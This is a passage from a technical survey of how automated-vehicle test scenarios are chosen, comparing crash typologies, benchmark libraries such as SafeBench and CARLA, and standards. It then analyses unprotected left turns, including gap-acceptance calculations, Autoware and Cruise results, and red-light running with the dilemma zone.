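The right-hand column is broader than the middle one in almost every row, mainly because each SafeBench category puts the ego vehicle in only one role. "Unprotected Left-turn" includes no case where an oncoming driver turns across the ego vehicle's path, and "Lane Changing" includes no case where another car cuts in. "Red-light Running" covers only cases where someone else runs the light. Xu and colleagues record red lights run by the ego vehicle under a separate measure of how well the software drives.

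Some names have also changed meaning. In SafeBench, an "obstacle" is a pedestrian or cyclist, while the US typology has a separate type for hitting objects. A "Vehicle Passing" scenario need not include a moving vehicle for the car to pass.

The eight categories include neither loss of control nor ordinary rear-end conflicts, in which the car ahead brakes or has stopped. A slow car ahead appears only as a reason to change lanes. The categories therefore omit both the most common crash type of 2004, lead vehicle stopped, and the type that caused the most lost functional years, control loss without prior action. CARLA's list includes a braking car ahead and a skid, so neither omission is due to the simulator.

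The proportions also changed. Xu and colleagues used four programs to generate 3,140 concrete scenarios, split almost evenly among the categories, and kept the 2,352 that carried over best from one piece of driving software to another. They kept 389 of the 390 lane-change scenarios but only 164 of the 400 in which a turning car meets a cyclist or pedestrian. Lane changes therefore make up 17% of the SafeBench tests, compared with about 6% of the crashes in the 2007 typology.

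### Longer lists and new scenarios under old headings

*ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) uses a large language model to generate new scenarios within SafeBench's eight categories. It calls these categories "base scenarios", and the model adds the details. Under "Vehicle Passing", for example, the oncoming car speeds up while the ego vehicle is in the oncoming car's lane.

Language models often wrote Scenic code that would not run, so Zhang and colleagues built a collection of working code fragments. They started with the examples that come with Scenic, then added fragments that GPT-4 wrote and they corrected by hand. Their system splits each new description into the other road user's behaviour, the road layout and the starting positions, then finds the closest fragment for each part and joins the fragments into a script. This produces more variety in what other road users do, but the scenarios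 still fall into the same eight categories. If a described behaviour resembles none of the fragments, the script will contain a different behaviour.

CARLA's makers lengthened the list of scenarios. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counts 39 in version 2.0 of the leaderboard. (CARLA's own page still mentions 10 scenarios from the NHTSA typology, probably a figure left over from an earlier version, and then lists 21 with three variants.) The scenarios now include joining a motorway from a slip road, avoiding a parked car's opening door, pulling out of a parking bay and letting an emergency vehicle through. Letting an emergency vehicle through has no counterpart in the US typology, because its categories describe how vehicles collide. In March 2025, CARLA moved the leaderboard to version 2.1, which changed the scoring but not the scenarios.

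Jia and colleagues added five scenarios to make 44. The leaderboard's official routes were 7 to 10 km long and contained many scenarios, so software that did badly overall might still have handled some of them well. The researchers replaced these routes with 220 routes of about 150 m, each containing a single scenario, with five routes per scenario. Some scenarios involve routine driving rather than emergencies, such as waiting at a red light and moving off when it turns green.

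They also replaced the crash types with five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs. An unprotected left turn at a signal counts towards both merging and traffic signs. A crossing car that runs a red light counts towards emergency braking and traffic signs. Grouping scenarios by skill helps developers see what to improve, but it makes the results hard to compare with crash data. The skills are also tested unevenly, with 16 scenarios (80 routes) for merging and two (10 routes) for giving way.

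*Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises SafeBench for having only eight scenarios. Its own 70 items draw on ISO 34504, an international standard for sorting scenarios, and on Euro NCAP and C-NCAP, the European and Chinese programmes that rate new cars for consumers. Many of the headings are car features, such as adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and parking. A conflict with a left-turning vehicle is one item under emergency braking. The list indirectly reflects crash data, since consumer programmes choose many of their tests because the crashes are common or severe.

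Researchers were still using the US typology as a benchmark in November 2026. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that turns a written description into the movements of all the vehicles in a scene. The generator produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 NHTSA types that could be expressed with public traffic data.

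Zeng and colleagues are mainly concerned with roles. Each road user is the attacker, the ego vehicle, a bystander or part of the background. If a program adjusts the attacker and the ego vehicle at the same time to create a dangerous cut-in that the ego vehicle can escape, it may simply move the attacker away, which removes the danger. Or the attacker may keep following the ego vehicle as the ego vehicle tries to get clear. Zeng and colleagues avoid both problems by first fixing the attacker's path against an ego vehicle that doesn't react. They then work out the ego vehicle's response, which may begin only after the attack has begun. The result is a threat and one way of avoiding it. A crash type doesn't include a way of avoiding the crash, because a crash record shows that somebody failed to avoid the collision but not whether anyone could have.

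Another library, ScenicRules' *Scenarios*, combines common manoeuvres with near-accident scenarios that its developers reconstructed from "DMV crash reports", presumably those that companies testing automated vehicles have to file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. If so, the near-accident scenarios are based on collisions involving automated vehicles and draw little on the police records behind the US typology.

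### Lists of what a driver must be able to do

A behavioural competency is something a vehicle must be able to do in traffic, such as getting through a roundabout or obeying a police officer who overrides the lights. Listing competencies doesn't require crash data. California PATH, a University of California transport research programme, published 28 competencies, and Waymo added 19 that it uses to test its own vehicles. PATH considered its 28 necessary but not sufficient for driving on public roads.

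Rao and colleagues used both kinds of list in their 2021 study for NHTSA. They wanted a few varied samples to find out which details a scenario description needs. They looked for situations with several road users, crash types common among human drivers, competencies, and situations NHTSA already had a procedure to test.

They began with the nine crash groups of Swanson and colleagues and left out control loss and road departure, which testers cannot stage. They merged pedestrians, cyclists and animals into one category, which left five. They kept four and swapped the fifth, conflicts with oncoming traffic, for a motorway merge from the competency lists.

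| Sample scenario | Share of crashes, 2011–2015 | Competencies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 31% | 4 |
| Lead vehicle changes lanes | 12% | 3 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 7% | 8 |
| Crossing paths | 20% | 4 |
| Motorway merge | not applicable | 6 |

The two columns rank the samples differently. Conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and animals have the smallest share of crashes but involve the most competencies. The merge has no crash share because the typology has no type for it. The lane-change sample differs from SafeBench's category because the other vehicle changes lanes in the sample.

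Rao and colleagues report that the five samples leave out 15 of the 36 crash types and 15 of the 47 competencies. The missing crash types include reversing into another vehicle, hitting an object, losing control and leaving the road. The missing competencies include dealing with roundabouts, roadworks, railway crossings, school buses and motorcyclists.

Oncoming traffic is probably the most serious gap. The samples cover neither the two opposite-direction crash types nor the competency of responding to an oncoming vehicle that strays into the lane. These crashes are few but severe, so selecting scenarios by frequency will tend to miss them, while selecting by harm would not. Rao and colleagues do not present the five scenarios as a safety test, and they write that their choice does not imply that the scenarios are necessary or sufficient for assessing an automated driving system.

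The study is also limited because it gives the planning and control software the true position and speed of everything in the scene. A vehicle could therefore do well in all five scenarios and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

### ISO 34502 and its three kinds of disturbance

ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard that grew largely out of work by Japanese car makers, divides the driving task into perceiving the surroundings, deciding what to do and making the car do it. Something can interfere with each of these, so the standard sorts critical scenarios by the kind of disturbance.

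Perception disturbances, such as low sun, dirt on a sensor or an object that reflects radar poorly, keep the vehicle from sensing its surroundings correctly. Traffic disturbances are actions by other road users, such as cutting in or braking suddenly. Vehicle-motion disturbances keep the vehicle from moving as commanded, for example when a gust of wind pushes it sideways or its tyres lose grip on ice.

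Users of the standard generate traffic scenarios by combining the road layout, the ego vehicle's manoeuvre, and the positions and movements of surrounding vehicles. A cut-in near a slip road is listed because it is possible, whether or not anyone has crashed that way. To keep the list manageable, the standard limits it to reasonably foreseeable scenarios. It uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark for which crashes a system should prevent.

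This approach adds most to the US typology on perception. Police reports record rain and darkness, but a human driver and a camera have trouble with different things. Li and colleagues simulated a pedestrian-crossing scenario in which the crash type would be the same with either of two detectors, with or without snow. Snow cut the camera-based detector's score from 0.88 to 0.07, while the detector that used lidar (a laser scanner) scored 0.62 in both conditions.

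ISO 34502 applies to motorways and similar limited-access roads, so its scenarios do not include unprotected left turns or red lights, two of the best-known categories in the crash-based lists. Engineers could extend the method to city junctions, but adding more directions of travel, traffic signals, pedestrians and cyclists would quickly increase the number of combinations.

### Scenario lists in regulations and consumer tests

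DGITM describes the list in the EU's 2022 approval rules as a minimum set of about ten scenarios, which cover typical intended manoeuvres and the other road users a vehicle is likely to meet during them. The manufacturer has to add critical scenarios from accident data, driving experience and risk analysis, including component failures. The rules require a safe response without prescribing what the vehicle should do.

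The UN's rules on test scenarios depend on the type of system. Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, includes guidance on three traffic disturbances: another car cuts in, the car ahead pulls out and reveals something in the lane, or the car ahead brakes. Such a short list is feasible for a system that stays in its lane on a motorway. For automated driving in general, governments agreed on a regulation in June 2026, and its 2024 groundwork sets requirements for choosing scenarios. According to DGITM, the scenarios have to include nominal, critical and failure situations, come from several sources and have partly random parameters, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare only for the test. Countries disagree about going further. Britain wants a shared scenario database, while DGITM found no clear method of selecting scenarios in Germany.

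GB/T 41798 of 2022, a recommended Chinese national standard for track tests of automated driving, groups its tests by what the vehicle has to respond to, such as traffic signals, pedestrians and surrounding vehicles. This makes it closer to a list of competencies than to a crash typology.

Consumer programmes go into more detail because they have to compare cars. *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios*, from the University of Waterloo's WISE Lab, is a simulator version of many tests in Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol for frontal collisions. Euro NCAP sets the test vehicle's speeds and defines the targets, which are a standard dummy car and dummy pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Fixed tests make the ratings fair, but manufacturers know them in advance and can design for them.

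DGITM would use a regulator's list of scenarios as a check on the manufacturer's own analysis. If a listed situation can occur in the vehicle's operational design domain and the manufacturer has not considered it, the regulator has reason to suspect that the manufacturer has missed others. A list with that purpose can be short and fairly general, as long as it is representative. In DGITM's view, a safe response to every scenario on the list should not count as a demonstration of safety, because that would make the regulator responsible for having chosen the right scenarios, and EU law places that burden on the manufacturer.

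### Starting from crashes or from the driving task

People who start from crash records point out that every situation on their list has caused injury or damage. The records also include numbers that help a developer who can't test everything choose what to test first. Rao and colleagues also argue that the situations in which people most often crash are worth testing whether a person or a machine is driving, though they concede that nobody knows whether automated vehicles will crash in the same proportions.

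Analysing the driving task can cover situations that have not happened yet, or that human drivers handle so well that they rarely appear in crash data. Rao and colleagues also argue that testing competencies might reveal automated-vehicle crashes that are uncommon among human drivers. DGITM found some evidence of gaps in existing lists in September 2024, when it asked a group of specialists to think of scenarios and they listed some that the published lists did not include.

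Unlike crash records, analysis doesn't show how often events occur. A table of combinations gives one cell each to an event that happens daily and one that happens once a century. DGITM acknowledges that experts will find it hard to show that their list is representative, especially of the most severe situations, and that a method for generating scenarios doesn't prove that the designers have covered everything foreseeable.

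DGITM suggests drawing up families of scenarios from several sources and combining them. The sources include detailed accident data, the manoeuvres that examiners assess in driving tests, and analysis of particular risks, such as a vehicle that avoids one road user and hits another. The same family may well appear more than once. DGITM accepts this repetition because it wants to find out what a manufacturer has overlooked, but it would have been a serious fault for Najm and colleagues, who wanted to add up the crashes.

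## Unprotected left turns

Most test lists for city driving include some version of the unprotected left turn, in which a vehicle turns left across oncoming traffic that no signal phase stops. The usual example is a junction where both directions get a plain green light at the same time. The turning driver has to give way, either by finding a gap between the oncoming cars or by waiting for the last of them to pass.

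In countries that drive on the left, such as Britain and Japan, the turn across oncoming traffic is the right turn. Engineers there have to mirror a scenario library written for American roads before using it.

### The turn and its near relatives

In a protected turn, the driver has a green arrow and oncoming traffic has a red light. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists 21 things an automated vehicle must be able to do, with separate entries for protected turns and unprotected left turns. It classes the protected turn as mainly a steering task and the unprotected left turn as a task that requires both steering and speed control. Without a green arrow, the vehicle has to decide when to go as well as follow the curve.

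The LTAP/OD crash type only partly overlaps with the unprotected left turn. Most unprotected left turns end without any conflict, and an LTAP/OD crash can also happen during a protected turn, as when an oncoming driver runs a red light and hits a car turning on a green arrow.

A left turn across oncoming traffic at a junction without signals is also unprotected under the definition above, but it is a different task. Stop signs may decide who goes first, and the turning driver may have to watch the cross street as well. A driver who turns left out of a side street can face three conflicts at once:

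| Conflict | Where the other vehicle comes from | What the turning vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn across path, opposite direction (LTAP/OD) | Straight ahead | Crosses the oncoming lane |
| Left turn across path, lateral direction (LTAP/LD) | The left | Crosses the near lane of the main road |
| Left turn into path (LTIP) | The right | Pulls into the far lane in front of a vehicle going the same way |

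LTAP/OD is the most common of the three in the United States, accounting for 26% of police-reported intersection crashes, according to *Injury mitigation estimates for an intersection driver assistance system* (2017).

A test named for unprotected left turns may cover only some of them. *Unprotected left turn with yield and traffic light evaluation scenario*, from the testing software company Foretellix, applies only at traffic lights. The ego vehicle slows to 2 km/h or less near the junction, another vehicle crosses the area where their paths overlap, and the ego vehicle then turns. A run in which the ego vehicle turned ahead of the oncoming car, which is riskier, would not match. The other vehicle may also come from the side, so a developer interested in oncoming traffic has to filter the results by direction, which the software records.

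### How large a gap the turn needs

Traffic engineers call the decision to go or wait "gap acceptance". Suppose a stopped car accelerates at 2 m/s² and has to travel 20 m before its rear bumper is out of the oncoming lane. Distance from rest is half the acceleration times the time squared, so the turn takes √(2 × 20 / 2), or about 4.5 seconds. With a margin of 1 second, the next oncoming car has to be at least 5.5 seconds away.

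The time needed doesn't depend on the oncoming car's speed, but the distance needed grows with that speed. The last column gives the same calculation for a truck that is 15 m longer and accelerates at only 1 m/s². The truck needs 9.4 seconds, including the margin.

| Speed of oncoming traffic | Gap needed by the car | Gap needed by the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 m/s (25 mph) | 61 m | 105 m |
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 82 m | 141 m |
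| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 109 m | 187 m |

Researchers measure the safety margin as post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving the shared area and the other entering it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats less than 1 second as aggressive driving and cites earlier work that counts it as a serious conflict and more than 2 seconds as normal. Increasing the margin from 1 second to 2 would raise the car's gap to 97 m at 15 m/s and 129 m at 20 m/s.

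Misjudging the oncoming car's speed can easily use up the margin. Suppose the turning driver accepts a gap of 82 m, thinking the oncoming car is doing 15 m/s when it is doing 20 m/s. The oncoming car arrives after 4.1 seconds, when the turning car has covered about 17 of its 20 m and its rear 3 m are still in the lane. An error of 3.4 m/s (12 km/h) would be enough to remove the margin. People find these speeds hard to judge because a car coming almost straight at them hardly moves across their field of view. Radar measures closing speed directly, so an automated vehicle with radar should make this mistake less often.

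A vehicle waiting to turn left from the opposite direction often hides the lane beside it, and better speed measurement doesn't help if the oncoming car is out of sight. If the turning driver can see only 50 m of that lane, a car just beyond the visible stretch, doing 15 m/s, will arrive in 3.3 seconds, more than a second before the turn is complete. Creeping forward usually improves the view and shortens the turn. With 12 m left to travel instead of 20, the turning car needs 3.5 seconds and a gap of 67 m, but it has to wait with its front end close to the oncoming lane.

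### Whether the other driver will slow down

The calculation assumes that the oncoming car keeps its speed, but real drivers often slow down. A car 60 m away at 15 m/s arrives in 4 seconds, too soon for the turning car to get clear. If the oncoming driver brakes gently, at 1 m/s², the car takes almost 4.8 seconds to arrive, which gives the turning car just enough time.

Some researchers model unprotected left turns as a game between the turning driver and the oncoming driver. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes earlier models in which the turning driver can turn or wait and the oncoming driver can keep going or slow down. Both drivers choose at the same time in one model, while in another, one driver chooses first and the other responds.

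An automated vehicle that never relies on other drivers to slow down may wait through a whole green phase in heavy traffic, while one that relies on them too readily will force them to brake. The planner in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) makes small probing moves to test whether the oncoming driver is cooperative before it commits to the turn. It had no collisions in 20 simulated turns and got stuck in one. Of the planners it was compared with, one deadlocked and another waited unnecessarily for the oncoming vehicle to pass. Twenty runs are too few to establish that the method is safe, because a planner that crashed on one turn in eight would still have about a 7% chance of completing 20 without a collision.

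### What human drivers get wrong

*Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes* (Choi, 2010) used data from a survey of crash scenes that Congress authorised in 2005. It found that the event that made the crash unavoidable was a left turn at an intersection in 22% of the surveyed crashes and a right turn in only 1%.

The table shows the reasons for the left-turn crashes by the type of traffic control on the turning driver's road. The percentages come from Choi's weighted counts and leave out crashes with other or unknown driver errors.

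| Critical reason | Traffic signal | Stop sign | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate surveillance (did not look properly) | 53% | 61% | 54% |
| False assumption about what another driver would do | 20% | 5% | 3% |
| Turned with an obstructed view | 11% | 18% | 18% |
| Misjudged a gap or another vehicle's speed | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| All other listed reasons | 9% | 7% | 13% |

The signal column most closely matches unprotected left turns, although it includes any crashes on a green arrow. Most drivers facing a stop sign were probably leaving side roads, so many of their crashes would have involved traffic from the side.

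Over half of the crashes in each column happened because the driver did not look properly. An automated vehicle monitors all directions continuously, so it should avoid many of these. Its advantage is smaller when the view is obstructed. Choi notes that the obstruction was typically another vehicle in traffic. Such a vehicle can also block cameras and laser scanners. *Evaluation of intersection crashes using naturalistic driving data*, a study of crashes recorded during everyday driving, also found that in LTAP/OD crashes, oncoming vehicles in a closer lane often hid the oncoming vehicle involved in the crash.

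False assumptions are about four times as common at signals as at stop signs. A driver might assume that an oncoming car will stop because the light has turned yellow. The equivalent in an automated vehicle is a prediction error.

Choi cautions that the critical reason is a subjective judgement and is not necessarily the cause of the crash. The survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which at least one light passenger vehicle was damaged badly enough to be towed.

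### Turning left and going straight

The ego vehicle's two possible roles in an LTAP/OD conflict can expose different faults.

| Kind of fault | Ego vehicle turns left | Ego vehicle goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misses a distant oncoming car or gets its speed wrong; treats a hidden stretch of road as empty | Notices too late that a waiting car has started to move |
| Prediction | Wrongly expects the oncoming car to slow down, stop or turn off | Expects the waiting car to keep waiting |
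| Planning | Accepts too short a gap, hesitates halfway or never goes | Relies on its right of way and brakes too late or too gently |

SafeBench's category tests the ego vehicle only when it is the one turning left. Rao and colleagues describe a crossing-path scenario, based on a draft NHTSA test, in which the ego vehicle always goes straight and an oncoming car turns across its path. In two of the three versions, the ego vehicle approaches at 25 mph while the oncoming car either slows from 25 to 15 mph or pulls away from rest before turning. In the third, the ego vehicle starts from rest. Rao and colleagues also note that the turning vehicle's length matters. At 15 mph, a 12 m bus takes about a second longer than a 5 m car to clear the lane.

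A driver going straight may have very little time to react. In the LTAP/OD crashes in *Evaluation of intersection crashes using naturalistic driving data*, the median time to collision was 1.44 seconds when the event that set off the crash occurred. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react would hit the other car before starting to brake. At 15 m/s, a car travels about 22 m in 1.44 seconds. An automated vehicle at that speed that began braking within 0.3 seconds, at 7 m/s², could stop in just under 21 m on a dry road. It would have more room if it had already slowed down for a car waiting to turn.

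Liu and colleagues tested both roles on Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track. They ran 99 situations with the ego vehicle going straight and 91 with it turning left, three times each. They left out situations that were trivially easy or in which they calculated that a crash was unavoidable. They gave the software the true positions of other vehicles, so none of the failures were due to perception.

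Autoware collided with the turning car in 165 of 297 runs (56%) when going straight, and collided in 7 of 273 runs (3%) when turning left. The two sets of situations were not matched for difficulty and included extra high-risk cases, so these figures do not measure how much more dangerous one role is than the other on the road.

In 102 of the 165 collisions, the other car began its turn while Autoware, travelling at 5 m/s (11 mph), was still 9 to 19 m from the point of conflict. Gentle braking, at about 1.3 m/s², would have stopped Autoware within 9.3 m. In 79 of these runs it braked only after a typical delay of 2.3 seconds, having already travelled more than 11 m, and in the other 23 it never braked. In the remaining 63 collisions, the other car turned when Autoware was almost at the conflict point, where braking could hardly have helped.

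In every run without a collision, Autoware was already slowing when the other car began to turn. Liu and colleagues noticed that at roundabouts, where Autoware has the right of way, it responds to an aggressive driver only once that driver enters its path. The same behavior may explain the late braking at junctions.

When Autoware turned left, it was usually very cautious. In 83% of the runs without a collision, at least 5 seconds passed between the oncoming car leaving the shared area and Autoware entering it. But in another 18 runs the two cars missed each other by less than a second, so near misses were more than twice as common as collisions.

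Excessive caution caused a different problem when the researchers let Autoware drive laps through simulated traffic. Autoware started a left turn on green, then slowed down and stopped in the junction, blocking the traffic behind it. Its prediction software ignored traffic lights, so it predicted that a car on the cross street would drive straight through a red light. A test that counts only collisions would not have detected this problem.

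Liu and colleagues also tested version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving on the real track, where it had to use its own sensors. In five test cases, a dummy car on a robotic platform turned left in front of the Tesla, and the Tesla avoided it every time. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a system that failed one in four such cases would still pass all five about 24% of the time.

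### The Cruise collision of June 2022

The best-documented left-turn collision of a driverless taxi happened in San Francisco around 11 p.m. on 3 June 2022. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise had received a permit to charge for driverless rides one day earlier. *Cruise Updates Software in 80 Robotaxis After Crash* (Hope, 2022) reports that two people were injured.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the taxi had begun an unprotected left turn when an oncoming car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, using a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that the car would turn right, into the taxi's path, and braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. The car instead left the lane, went straight and hit the taxi's right rear.

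In the example above, a car turning left needs a gap of 61 m when oncoming traffic is doing 25 mph and 98 m at 40 mph. Cruise did not state how far away the other car was, so its report doesn't show whether the taxi should have started the turn. According to the report, the taxi made a wrong prediction and then braked, which left it standing in the junction. Gap acceptance is based on the car finishing its turn, so the original gap was no longer enough once the taxi had braked.

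Cruise argued that the software had to choose between two risks and, given what it knew, chose the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. The police found the other driver most at fault, but Cruise acknowledged that its software might not have correctly predicted the other car's sudden change of path or reacted to it sufficiently. Both can be true, because a driver can be to blame for a crash that better software would have avoided. Cruise concluded that its updated software would have taken a different path and prevented the crash.

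After the crash, Cruise stopped its whole fleet from making unprotected left turns and reduced its operating area. It installed the new software on 6 July and then gradually brought the turns back. Cruise formally recalled the earlier software, which had been in 80 vehicles, only in late August, when no repairs remained to be made. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), NHTSA had suggested a recall notice as the right way to inform the public.

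Cruise reported that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, and at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as one in 26,000 turns. The figure also counts only incidents of this kind, and police records don't provide a human rate per turn for comparison.

### Driverless fleets since then, and the option of avoiding the turn

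There is little public evidence about how driverless fleets handled unprotected left turns in 2025 and 2026, but the fleets still drive on the kinds of road where such turns are common. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo suspended its motorway service across the United States in November 2026, leaving its taxis mainly on local roads and minor state highways.

Waymo also issued a recall that month, partly because of problems at junctions where a person directs traffic. A police officer who holds back oncoming cars makes a left turn protected even if the signal shows a plain green, and a vehicle that misreads the officer's gesture may wait needlessly or go at the wrong time. But the recall does not show how often Waymo's taxis have trouble with ordinary left turns.

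To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many unprotected left turns a fleet completes, what gaps it accepts, how often it gets stuck, and how many conflicts it has as the turning vehicle and as the oncoming one. Waymo's conflict typology already separates these two roles, so the company could presumably report conflicts by role.

A fleet operator can also plan routes that avoid unprotected left turns, for example by making three right turns or turning left at a junction with a green arrow. Critics can object that the fleet will then have few left-turn crashes because it makes few left turns, and that its software may be no better prepared when a closed street leaves no other route.

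One argument for avoiding unprotected left turns is that passengers are safer if the vehicle doesn't attempt a manoeuvre it can't do well. An operational design domain is meant to restrict a vehicle to what it can handle, and Cruise used such a restriction for about a month while it prepared a fix. The argument is good as long as the operator discloses the restriction and doesn't present the low number of crashes as evidence of skill. A fair comparison would also count crashes per trip, to include the risks of the longer route.

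Those risks may be considerable. When Liu and colleagues had Autoware turn right while another vehicle came straight on, it collided in 36 of 111 runs (32%), compared with 3% for its left turns. The situations were not matched, but it is not clear that three right turns would have been safer for this software. Route planning also cannot stop other drivers from turning left in front of the ego vehicle, and Autoware crashed in more than half of its runs in that situation.

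## Red-light running

Crashes in which a driver ran a red light killed about 1,100 people a year in the United States from 2021 to 2023, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. Around half of the dead were pedestrians, cyclists or people in vehicles other than the one that ran the light. In test lists, "red-light running" usually means the danger that such drivers pose to an automated vehicle, while in defect investigations it means that the automated vehicle ran the light.

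### The other driver's red light and the ego vehicle's

In the red-light scenarios in CARLA and SafeBench, another driver runs the light. CARLA's description includes junctions both with and without signals, which can't be right because a junction without signals has no red light. Xu and colleagues score the ego vehicle's own red-light violations separately.

To avoid the crossing car, the ego vehicle has to detect it, predict that it won't stop, and brake. None of this requires recognizing traffic lights, so software that can't recognize them could pass the test by braking for anything about to cross the vehicle's path. The same software would run a red light at an empty junction.

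A vehicle that reads every signal correctly can also fail the crossing-car test if its prediction software assumes that drivers facing a red light will stop. Drivers nearly always do, and without that assumption a vehicle can stop needlessly, as Autoware did in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

A better clue is whether the crossing car is slowing down. If it is traveling at 15 m/s (34 mph) and hasn't begun to slow 25 m from its stop line, it would have to brake at 4.5 m/s² to stop in time, which is hard but possible. If it still hasn't slowed at 15 m, it would need to brake at 7.5 m/s², about the limit on a dry road, so it will almost certainly run the light.

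At that moment the crossing car is 1 second from its stop line. If the vehicles' paths meet 10 m beyond the line, a collision is 1.7 seconds away and the ego vehicle has 25 m left. The quick-reacting automated vehicle in the left-turn example could stop in time, since it needed just under 21 m. But if a building hides the crossing car until it reaches its stop line, the ego vehicle has only 10 m and can slow only to about 12 m/s before the impact. A test designer can therefore control whether the collision is avoidable by changing the building's position.

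The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light* describes a crash in San Francisco on 3 November 2023. A driverless Waymo taxi and a car beside it had entered a junction on green when the fleeing car hit them both, then struck two pedestrians on the pavement. Police said nobody in the taxi was hurt. The driver in the next lane didn't avoid the crash either, which suggests that there was little time to react, though better software might still have made a difference. A table of crashes by category would list this one under red-light running by another vehicle.

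### What counts as running a red light

A workable definition is that a vehicle runs a red light if it crosses the stop line while the signal for its lane and direction is a steady red, unless a traffic rule or authorised person permits the movement. If there is no stop line, the edge of the junction is used instead. The table applies this definition to some awkward cases under the rules of most US states.

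| What the vehicle does | Red-light running? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enters late on yellow and is still in the junction when the light turns red | No | It crossed the line before red. A few states have stricter rules about entering on yellow. |
| Waits inside the junction to turn left and finishes the turn on red | No | It crossed the line before red. |
| Stops at a red light, then turns right | No | Most of the United States allows this unless a sign forbids it. New York City generally doesn't. |
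| Turns right on red without stopping | Yes | The permission applies only after a full stop. |
| Stops at a red light, then drives on before it turns green | Yes | Stopping first doesn't help if the vehicle is going straight. |
| Drives past dark signals without stopping | No | There is no red light. Most states require drivers to treat the junction as an all-way stop, so this breaks a different rule. |
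| Drives past a flashing red light without stopping | No | A flashing red has the same meaning as a stop sign. |
| Crosses on red because a police officer waves it through | No | The officer's direction overrides the signal. |
| Crosses on green although an officer is holding traffic back | No | The vehicle disobeys the officer, which is a separate offence. |

Three of the "no" rows describe dangerous driving. A vehicle could ignore dark signals, flashing red lights and police officers without being counted as running a red light. A developer who wants to know whether a vehicle can tell when it may enter a junction has to count these failures together with red-light running.

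To apply the definition, the vehicle needs to recognise the signal's colour and know which signal governs its lane, what the local law allows, and whether a person in the road has authority to direct traffic. Hogan asks what a driverless taxi should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. Under the definition above, going would be a violation if that person had no such authority, but a uniform is about the only evidence of authority a camera can supply.

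Investigators use a broader category. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the notice that opened an investigation of Tesla, includes red-light complaints about cars that failed to stay stopped, stop fully, or detect and display the signal correctly. A car can display the wrong colour without running the light. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, also covers attempted violations. Including attempts makes sense for a system with a human supervisor, because otherwise the system would look safer the more often drivers had to intervene to prevent a violation.

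### Three crash geometries

The US typology classifies crashes by violation before geometry, so its total for red-light crashes combines several kinds of conflict, which differ in where the other vehicle comes from and how long it blocks the road.

| Geometry | Vehicle that runs the light | Vehicle that has the right to go |
|---|---|---|
| Straight against straight | Goes straight | Goes straight on the cross street |
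| Straight against a left-turner | Goes straight | Turns left, from the opposite direction or from the cross street |
| Left-turning violator | Turns left | Goes straight, from the opposite direction or on the cross street |

When both vehicles go straight, they often meet at full speed, but the crossing car blocks the ego vehicle's lane only briefly. A 5 m car doing 15 m/s clears a 3.5 m lane in less than 0.6 seconds, so an ego vehicle that can't stop in time may still be able to slow down just enough to pass behind it. A car turning left at 6 m/s blocks the same lane for 1.4 seconds, so a little braking is less likely to be enough. However, the turning car's lower speed gives the ego vehicle more time to see it coming.

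At some junctions, the green light for oncoming traffic stays on after the left-turning driver's green has ended. The turning driver may then wrongly expect an oncoming driver to stop, even if nobody runs a red light.

SafeBench and CARLA's leaderboard stage only the first geometry, with the ego vehicle on the street that has the green light. To cover the hazard more fully, a designer would add two tests. In one, the ego vehicle turns left and an oncoming car runs the red light. In the other, the ego vehicle goes straight and another car turns left on red. Testing whether the ego vehicle itself obeys the light doesn't require any of these geometries, or even a second vehicle.

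### The dilemma zone

Some drivers run red lights because they are distracted or in a hurry. Others are too close to stop comfortably when the light turns yellow, but too far away to reach the junction before it turns red. Traffic engineers call this stretch of road the dilemma zone.

Suppose a driver is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), takes 1 second to react and brakes at 3 m/s². The car travels 20 m before the driver brakes. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 400 / 6, which is about 67 m. The total stopping distance is about 87 m.

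At 20 m/s, a car travels 80 m during a 4-second yellow. If it needs 87 m to stop, a driver between 80 m and 87 m from the stop line when the yellow begins can't stop before the line or reach it before the light turns red. A driver who continues at that speed from 83 m crosses the line about 0.15 seconds after the light turns red.

To remove the zone, the yellow has to last long enough for the car to cover its own stopping distance. With speed v, reaction time t, deceleration a and yellow time Y, this means:

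vY ≥ vt + v² / 2a

Dividing by v gives Y ≥ t + v / (2a). In the example, that is 1 + 20 / 6, or about 4.3 seconds. The table gives the results for other speeds.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance covered in a 4-second yellow | Yellow needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 53 m | 60 m | 3.5 s |
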